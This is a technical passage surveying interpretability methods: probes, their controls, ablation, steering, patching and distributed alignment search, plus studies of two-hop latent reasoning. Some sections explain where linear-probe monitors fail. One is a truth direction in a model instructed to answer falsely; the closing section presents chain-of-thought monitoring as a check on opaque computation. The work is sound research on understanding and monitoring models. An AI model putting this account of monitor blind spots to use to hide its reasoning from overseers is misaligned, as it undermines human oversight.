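Karim and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judgement about individual cases. Let $V$ be the correct value, $H$ the vector at the answer position and $Y$ the candidate the model chooses. The mutual information $I(V;H)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $V$ that comes from knowing $H$. For four equally likely options, it can be at most 2 bits. They define

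$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

and call $\eta$ the routing efficiency. The model computes $Y$ from $H$, and processing cannot add information about $V$, so $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to a probe $f$, which also sees only $H$:

$$I(V;H) - I(V;Y) \;\geq\; I(V;f(H)) - I(V;Y)$$

If the probe's output carries more information about the correct value than the model's answer does, the model has provably left some available information unused. This comparison doesn't require estimating $I(V;H)$, which is difficult for vectors with thousands of entries.

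The proof is sound, but applying it requires an upper limit on $I(V;Y)$, and Karim and colleagues mostly work with a lower one. They use Fano's inequality, which for $M$ equally likely candidates and an error rate $\varepsilon$ gives

$$I(V;Y) \;\geq\; \log M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log(M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. Imagine a model that always picks the option after the correct one, and A when the correct one is D. It gets every question wrong. Fano's inequality guarantees only $2 - 0 - 1.585 = 0.415$ bits, but the answer reveals the correct option exactly, so the true figure is the full 2 bits. A high error rate therefore cannot show that the model used little information.

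For Qwen2.5-3B, Karim and colleagues put the formula's value at about 0.45 nats for the model's answers (a nat is 1.44 bits) and 2.32 nats for the probe. They call the probe's figure only a rough proxy because it covers only errors. Both figures are lower bounds at best, so the difference between them doesn't prove a gap. A direct estimate of $I(V;Y)$ would need a table of correct values against chosen ones, which has 2,500 cells for 50 candidates, but the experiment had only 800 trials.

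High efficiency also doesn't guarantee correct answers. If a model calls every true statement false and every false statement true, its answers determine the truth completely, so $I(V;Y)$ is 1 bit and $\eta$ is 1, the maximum. That score is right in one sense, since the model must use the truth to get every answer wrong, but it means $\eta$ can't be used to detect such a model. Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, scores zero wherever it answers 8 regardless of the list's length, because an answer that never varies carries no information.

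$\eta$ also doesn't measure whether information reaches the answer position, because $H$ is the vector at that position. If "apple" never gets there in readable form, a practical estimate of the available information will be low too, and the ratio can look normal.

A deeper problem is that the definition, taken strictly, counts every fact in the prompt as having reached the last token's vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that gave the same vector. The last vector thus identifies the whole prompt, so $I(V;H)$ is always at its maximum of $\log M$, and $\eta$ becomes $I(V;Y)/\log M$, which depends only on the model's answers.

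"Available" must therefore mean available to some limited reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced a measure for this. For a family $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(H \to V) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(V) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid H)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{F}}(V)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in the family can reach without seeing the vector, and $H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid H)$ is the lowest with it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the idea with encryption, which makes the information in a text unusable to a reader without destroying it. Decryption makes it usable again. The layers of a model can do something similar, so usable information can grow with processing. With this version in the denominator, $\eta$ can exceed 1 at a middle layer, but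 at least it measures something that differs between models.

### The chosen word and the scores behind it

Even a proven gap may lie entirely in the last step, where the model turns its scores into one word. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model's scores for the two options be $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the last vector is right on every error, but so is anyone who looks at the second score, which is $-2$ or $-1$ depending on $Z$. Nothing was lost before the final choice. (By an extension of the injectivity proof, sketched in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the full output distribution almost surely identifies the prompt too.)

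A fairer comparison is between a probe on the last vector and a probe on the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two on 193 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. The vector probe was right on 14.0% and the score probe on 18.1%, and the difference in their prediction loss was indistinguishable from zero. With 20 training examples per word, neither probe was good, so the test could have missed a real difference. The comparison matters for monitoring because output scores are easier to obtain than activations and are sometimes available for models whose activations are not.

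### What the probe has to beat

A probe can decode any fact the text states literally from the tokens that state it, often from their embeddings alone. Decoding "apple" at the token "apple", for example, doesn't show what the model has computed from the text. A probe result is informative when the property isn't written at that position, such as who owns the apple or whether a sentence is true. The baseline is a classifier that sees only the text or the token embeddings.

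A probe at the answer position has the same problem, since it can learn which words occurred in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes on four code models to predict the final value of a variable in a short program. The probes did about three times as well as random guessing over all possible values, but no better than guessing among the values that appear in the program. On the task with boxes, probes recovered an object's original place in 54% to 87% of cases and its place after the moves in at most 29%.

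In *Legible Failures*, the prompt's assignments stay fixed and only the name in the question changes. A probe that relied only on which words were present, or on the most recent one, would stay at 12.5% accuracy. Probe accuracy averaged about 50% across the 16 models, so most of the probes detected something specific to the question.

The control with random labels goes back to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. There is no pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

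$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was therefore only 4.5, which makes its accuracy much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity.

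A probe's control has to rule out the specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

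Researchers disagree about what control tasks establish. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on a random-label task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may contain information that helps predict even random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) goes further and argues that learning the task and extracting the property are the same thing in terms of information, so researchers should always use the strongest probe they can. That follows if the question is how much information the activations contain, but it is poor advice for studying what the model's own next layer could extract, because a probe that does most of the computation itself gives a misleading answer.

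Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, offer a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model rather than from the probe itself. They take a model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid, and train a probe to predict the robot's intermediate states from the model's activations. They then recompute those states under different rules for the same commands and train a second probe on the new labels. If the alternative rules are no harder to learn but the first probe is more accurate, the difference must come from something the model learned in training. The method requires a world whose rules researchers can rewrite, which is possible for a toy robot but difficult for properties such as honesty or harmfulness.

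## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses what a probe has decoded, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes. However, later layers often respond to a different direction, which can be almost perpendicular to the probe's.

### Why the two directions differ

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Let $z$ be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $n$ be something unrelated that varies just as much, such as how formal the text is. The activation is

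$$x = (z + n,\; 0.1\,n)$$

and the next layer uses only the first coordinate. A probe limited to that coordinate would make mistakes whenever $n$ outweighs $z$. The second coordinate holds no information about truth by itself, but a probe can use it to cancel $n$:

$$1\cdot(z+n) - 10\cdot(0.1\,n) = z$$

The best probe therefore has weights $w = (1, -10)$ and recovers the truth perfectly. Its direction is 84° away from the only direction the next layer uses.

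If we erase the probe's direction with the ablation formula, the first coordinate changes from $z+n$ to $0.99z+n$. The next layer gets almost the same input, so the output barely changes. The ablation removed almost none of the signal the model uses, so this result doesn't show that the model doesn't use information about truth.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem with classifiers trained on brain scans. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains that a classifier's weights can reflect correlations among its inputs rather than the true sources of a signal. The standard correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $z$ and $n$ are independent and each has variance 1, this gives

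$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the coordinate that varies with truth. But the result would be the same if the next layer used only the second coordinate, so the correction can't replace an intervention.

### Erasing what the probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove many directions from a model's activations, because information can survive the loss of one. They train a linear probe, project its directions out, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measure how much worse the model performs.

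Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT, an earlier language model trained to fill in missing words. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in its input. As a control, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
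|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. To check that the loss of other information hadn't caused the damage, Elazar and colleagues supplied the part of speech as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer, which restored accuracy to 97%. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties they studied, probe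 accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removing the property.

The finding about phrases applies only to the last layer and depends on the task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they masked the words BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

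Repeated projection also removes information other than the target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that two alternatives are more selective. Mean projection removes the direction between the average activations of the classes, and LEACE calculates a small edit that prevents every linear probe from detecting the target information.

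### Steering and patching

Researchers can also write a different value into the activation instead of deleting the old one. The smallest edit that changes a linear probe's output by $\delta$ is

$$\Delta x = \frac{\delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the two-coordinate example, changing "false" to "true" requires $\delta = 2$. This flips the probe's output but moves the first coordinate by only 0.02, so the model behaves as before. A much larger push along the same direction would change the model's output, but so would a large push in many other directions. Steering results therefore need a comparison with equally large pushes in random directions.

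Patching takes the new value from another run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), erasure tests what happens without the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used both steering and patching to study counting. They asked six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters to count a row of identical items without written reasoning. A linear readout at the answer position explained at least 94% of the variance in held-out counts at all four depths they examined.

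They then moved the activation along the readout's direction to the values for other counts. In one model, a shift of twenty counts moved the last-layer vector by 57% of the distance between two genuine count states. At nearly every layer of every model, these shifts did not change the answers.

Next, Dai and Fan patched in the last-layer vector from a run with a different count. Patching the whole vector transferred the first token of the other run's answer in 20 of 20 trials for every model. The output layer computes that token from this vector alone, so this result was guaranteed, but it confirms that the patch works. Patching only the linear coordinate never transferred the answer, at any depth. Patching everything except that coordinate worked as well as the full patch, but the coordinate made up only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two count states, so this was nearly a full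 patch. Dai and Fan conclude only that the linear coordinate doesn't carry the answer.

In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, a full patch at the answer position reliably transferred the answer only from layer 68 on. When the patch was made earlier, later layers mostly overrode it with information from other positions. By the last layer, the answer was in the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to number tokens. In five of the six models, patching only this part of the vector transferred the answer. Patching the rest, which held most of the difference between the original and patched-in vectors, transferred nothing. The same was true when the models copied or looked up a number, so this is a general output format, not a code for counting.

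### Searching for directions by their effect

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) doesn't need a probe. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, designed it to search for directions whose replacement changes the output in a predicted way. The user first names a variable that the network might compute along the way, such as whether two of its inputs are equal. The method then runs the network on a base input and a source input, and replaces part of the base activation $h_b$ with the same part of the source activation $h_s$:

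$$h_b' = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The columns of $P$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one. Gradient descent adjusts them to make the network respond as if only the named variable had taken its value from the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate DAS with a two-neuron network that returns "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20°, so each neuron mixes the two. With a base of (false, true) and a source of (true, true), replacing the first input's value with the source's should make the output true, but replacing the first neuron's activation leaves it false. If we undo the rotation before the swap, replacing the first coordinate gives the right output every time. DAS has to find such a rotation in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

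Basic DAS requires the user to try different values of $k$, while the version in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns $k$ along with the directions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that a probe's weights also define a subspace and that the same kind of analysis applies to it, so researchers can compare directions chosen for decodability with directions chosen for their effect.

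### The calendar-date study

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, made this comparison with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe recovered the day of the year with an $R^2$ of 0.981. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly. Erasing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, about as much as erasing a random subspace. Erasing four directions trained for their effect on the model's answers lowered accuracy to 0%.

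They found the same contrast in three other models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and in Gemma 2 2B on single-digit addition. On addition, the probe was perfectly accurate, but erasing what it found did not lower the model's accuracy, while erasing the trained subspace lowered it by 68 points.

The average angle between the probe's subspace and the trained one was 88°. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and for random two-dimensional ones the expected angle is

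$$\arccos\sqrt{2/2304} \approx 88.3^{\circ}$$

So the probe's subspace overlaps with the trained one no more than chance would predict. The two subspaces could still track the same variable. In the two-coordinate example, both directions did, even though the probe's direction was 84° from the one the next layer used.

Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but they trained the four directions by deleting them rather than by swapping values between runs. They say this finds where the computation is vulnerable. A deletion can do damage for reasons unrelated to dates. Erasing the four directions raised the prediction loss by 69, whereas uniform guessing over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5 per token, so the model was confidently wrong. In that layer, the features most closely aligned with the subspace responded to forms of "to be". However, the drop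 in accuracy was 12.6 times the average drop on 240 prompts unrelated to dates, so the damage was fairly specific.

The study is good evidence that Gemma doesn't need the probe's directions in that layer. I am more cautious about the claim that the four trained directions hold the date calculation. The probe may detect little more than which date words the prompt contains, since a similar probe on Pythia-1.4B reached an $R^2$ of 0.956 before the model was trained.

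### A truth direction that the model partly uses

Erasing a probe's direction sometimes changes the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly. A direction at the answer position in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Erasing it flipped 18.1% of the answers.

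To see which part of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the truth direction, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to that feature. Removing 16 features that ranked high both ways flipped 12.1% of answers, two-thirds of the effect of the whole direction. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the direction flipped only 6.8%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 0.7%.

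Removing the most aligned features had less effect on the answers, even though it took away more than twice as much of the activation and shifted the probe's output about three times as much. Alignment does not account for how strongly a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe's output therefore contained information about what the model used, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide.

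In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The direction seems to supply evidence for answering "True", so erasing it doesn't make the model honest. All these results come from one layer of one model.

### How regularisation changes the direction

Part of the gap between probes and models comes from how researchers fit the probe. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations (perpendicular directions in which the coordinates are uncorrelated), the fitted weight is

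$$w_i = \frac{\text{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}_i$ is the covariance with the target, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along the direction and $n$ is the number of examples. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use this formula to explain why unregularised probes, with $\lambda = 0$, can go wrong. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_i\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_i\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the direction's variance shrinks. With 8,000 examples, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_i = 0.001$, the weight is about 11, all of it noise. The penalty stops the denominator from getting that small.

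In the two-coordinate example, the probe puts its large weight on the low-variance second coordinate. A penalty of $\lambda/n = 1$ changes the weights from $(1, -10)$ to about $(0.33, -0.03)$, only 6° from the direction the next layer uses. The probe becomes less accurate because it no longer cancels $n$.

Emneby and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B with prompts that give a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They swapped the coordinate along a given direction between two people and measured how far the predicted decade was from the other person's birth decade.

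| Direction | Probe error | Error after the swap | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Best ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error was also 13.7 with no swap, so the unregularised direction had essentially no effect. Its probe error rose to 0.38 on held-out people, above the ridge probe's 0.28, which could have served as a warning. There was no such warning in a small transformer trained on an artificial prediction task, where the unregularised probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even on held-out data, but steering along it still did nothing.

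"Best" here means best in the swap test. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one whose swaps worked best. Too large a penalty made the swaps worse. Regularisation alone doesn't guarantee that swaps will work, since the calendar-date probe was also a ridge probe. The theory covers only probes for continuous quantities, whereas most monitors use logistic probes for yes-or-no properties.

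### When an ablation changes nothing

An ablation can have no effect even though the model normally uses the information, because other components, including normally inactive ones, may compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that a model may also store a feature in more than one place.

In the counting study, for example, changing the linear coordinate at the answer position had no effect, but Dai and Fan also shifted the count at every item in the row. In three of the six models, shifts in the middle layers moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift, while random shifts of the same size mostly had little effect. These models seem to collect the count across the items and transfer it to the answer position later, in another form. Editing only the answer position would have missed this. Shifting the count had no effect in the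 other three models, but Dai and Fan tested only a few layers and may have missed the right ones.

### When a patch changes too much

Patching can also produce effects that don't occur in normal processing. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

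With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, but the output is the same as we would expect if the direction held the input's value.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts introduce Mary and John, say that John gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Patching along a direction that DAS found in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction that DAS found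 in the residual stream passed the same check. The MLP layer might instead hold two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned directions with whole-state patches in general. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer the opposite way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction trained with DAS moved the answer on movie reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit, and most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match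 the effect of replacing the input. They recommend whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training.

### The minimum evidence for "unused"

If a fact is stated in the prompt, we can first test whether the model uses it without access to activations. We change the fact, for instance from KEY1 = "apple" to KEY1 = "pear", and check whether the model's output probabilities change. If they hardly change, the model makes little use of the fact anywhere. If they change more, whole-state patches between the two runs can show which positions and layers matter.

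This doesn't work so easily for properties the model has to work out, such as whether a statement is true, because changing them usually changes much else in the text. A claim that such information is unused needs at least the following:

- A probe decodes the information better than its controls do, in cases where the right answer depends on it.
- The intervention covers every position where probes can decode the information, and newly trained probes fail afterwards. Erasing one direction isn't enough.
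- The output changes no more than it does after random edits of the same size. Researchers should check the scores as well as the chosen word, since the illusory direction in GPT-2 Small halved the model's preference but flipped only 4.2% of its answers.
- The same intervention does change the output in cases where the model is known to use the information. Otherwise, the test may simply be too weak to detect use.

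Even then, the claim holds only for the tested layers and prompts, and for information that this type of probe can recover. The calendar-date and counting studies support only the narrower claim that the model doesn't depend on a particular direction at a particular place. The model may still use the date or the count.

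## Information that arrives too late: two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first has to identify John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name. He is the bridge entity between the two steps. The model can look up his wife, Yoko Ono, only after this first step, in whatever layers remain.

Biran and colleagues studied this in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-step queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, if a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", its answer to the full question doesn't show that it first identified Lennon.

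They then compared successes with failures in which the model correctly completed "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" separately but got the combined question wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors.

### From "Imagine" to the last word

Biran and colleagues decoded entities with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself instead of a trained probe. They used a separate prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with an "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with one from the two-step question and let the model continue the text. If it described John Lennon, they counted Lennon as decoded.

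In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became decodable at the word "Imagine" around layer 9 in the successful cases. It appeared at the last word around layer 15, followed by the final answer around layer 16. To check that information moved between the two words, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last word to "Imagine" seven layers at a time. This test and two others detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of successful cases, mostly in the middle layers.

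The bridge entity was often as easy to decode when the model failed:

| Model (layers) | Failures tested | Bridge decoded at its own token, successes / failures | Answer decoded at last token, successes / failures | Failures repaired by back-patching, bridge token / last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 351 | 56% / 41% | 73% / 47% | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 413 | 49% / 48% | 71% / 33% | 32% / 36% |
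| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 371 | 46% / 46% | 74% / 40% | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 595 | 63% / 57% | 86% / 50% | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 202 | 75% / 78% | 80% / 65% | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 372 | 73% / 61% | 77% / 52% | 63% / 62% |

Across the six models, the bridge was decodable at its own token in 41% to 78% of failures and 46% to 75% of successes. The final answer was decodable at the last token in 33% to 65% of failures and 71% to 86% of successes. Most of the difference between failures and successes therefore arises after the first lookup.

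The right answer could be decoded at the last token in surprisingly many failures, and the method may be partly responsible. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, so a vector from a late layer could land in an early one. This gave the model another chance to look up Lennon's wife, and some of the decoded answers may come from that second run.

The evidence on timing is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge became decodable about three layers later in failures than in successes, the largest delay among the six models. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it became decodable slightly earlier in failures. Five of the six models showed a more consistent difference: information moved to the last word's position at an earlier layer when the model failed. In LLaMA 3 8B's failures, this happened around layer 7 on average, whereas the bridge first became decodable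 around layer 12. But the test for failures was looser because it counted any change in the generated text, so it may have included transfers unrelated to the bridge.

### Back-patching

If the bridge comes too late, giving the model more layers to process it should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved the vector at one position after a later layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again and inserted it at the same position after an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

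$$x_i^{\ell_t} \leftarrow x_i^{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

For example, the vector at "is" after layer 20 might replace the one after layer 8, and layers 9 to 32 would then process it. The patch adds no outside information, because the model computed the vector itself from the same question. Patching repaired between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position.

However, these figures count a failure as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and the best pair differs from question to question. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent chance of one in a thousand of producing the right answer by luck, the repair rate would already be

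$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

Real pairs aren't independent, and a lucky hit on a name like Yoko Ono is probably much rarer than that. The successful pairs in LLaMA 2 13B also fit the theory's prediction that, at the last word, moving a vector from an upper layer to a lower one works best. So most of the repairs are probably real, but 66% is far above what anyone could achieve on new questions without knowing the answers. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, and they expect written reasoning to work much better.

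### Why later layers lack the second fact

Even if information about Lennon reaches the last word with many layers left, those layers may be unable to look up his wife. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this to how models learn single facts. When a training text says "The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono", Lennon's name is in the input, so the lower layers can retrieve the answer. The upper layers only have to turn that answer into a word, so this example doesn't force them to store the fact as well.

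They tested this by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about invented entities. The training data stated every fact separately, but used only some of them in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training. When the second fact had appeared only in isolation, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly.

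Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the network ran the same four layers twice and fed the result of the first pass into the second, like built-in back-patching. This looped version succeeded on every type of two-step question they tested.

The same explanation may apply to models trained on ordinary text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, couldn't combine two of those facts without writing out their reasoning. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining, perhaps because the pretraining fact had appeared in many more contexts.

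### Reading a word before its meaning is settled

A model can also interpret a word in the prompt too late. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes a prompt in which John sets out to fish and walks to the bank, followed by a question about whether he can use an ATM there. The vector at "bank" has to incorporate the fishing clue before the question's tokens draw on that vector. Otherwise, the model may answer as if John were at a financial institution. The paper calls this a race condition, the programmer's term for a fault in which parallel processes finish in the wrong order.

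Researchers tested Gemma-2-9b on ambiguous words, on countries whose capitals the prompt had renamed, and on professions whose holder's gender the prompt revealed. Adding up to five unrelated sentences lowered accuracy sharply, even though the prompts were at most about 200 tokens long. Blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy only when it was done in the first half of the network. The logit lens showed the model's eventual yes or no from around layer 20, about halfway up. If the model interprets "bank" correctly only after that point, the interpretation comes too late to affect the answer, so a probe there could detect the riverbank meaning while the model still answers as if the word meant a financial bank.

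Back-patching the vector at "bank" from the upper half to the lower half improved accuracy on all three tasks. This could have worked because the vector was already correct or because it went through more processing. To test this, Lepori and colleagues kept the inserted vector unchanged through all the layers between its new and old positions. The results were similar, which suggests that the problem was that the correct vector formed too late. In some failures, though, the word never acquired the right meaning in any layer.

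They also searched over layer pairs for each question, but they used random noise as a control for luck. The noise helped only slightly, even with 20 attempts at each layer tested. It was at most 5% of the activation's size, probably a much smaller change than replacing one layer's vector with another's, so the control makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### A partner's expertise, readable early and effective late

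The layer where a probe works best may also be a poor place to change what the model does. Okamoto and Sarti (*Encoded Early, Used Late*, 2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe at the last token before the model's next turn identified the partner's level of expertise with 79% accuracy at layer 8, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy was near chance by layer 40 of 80.

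Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise and added the difference between their activations at one layer. They measured the effect with a probe on the last layer they sampled:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's confidence that the partner has the level found in the source conversation. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it carried over fully. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on.

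This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use the early information. Adding the full difference replaces the vector at that position with the source conversation's vector, but the earlier tokens still come from the original conversation. Attention above layer 8 can copy information about the original partner's expertise from those tokens again and override the patch. Dai and Fan saw later layers do this in the same model when they patched counts. So information about expertise at other tokens could affect the model's reply even if the early signal at the last token doesn't.

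The measure is also only an indirect guide to what the model writes. The probe reads the last layer, where partner expertise was barely decodable on held-out examples. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but they barely changed the next-token probabilities overall, with a divergence of around $10^{-8}$. Still, the result shows that layer 8 of the last token is a bad place to steer the model's later state, at least in this one model and small set of conversations.

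### Writing the intermediate result down

When a model writes out its reasoning, a result that arrives too late in one pass through the network can be used in the next. Within a single pass, a model with $L$ layers can chain at most $L$ layer updates between the prompt and the next token, however long the prompt is. If the model writes $k$ tokens before its answer, each token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, which raises the limit to $(k+1)L$.

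Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a general measure. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning, and calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A chain of dependent steps longer than the limit has to pass through the text somewhere, which is one reason to monitor what models write.

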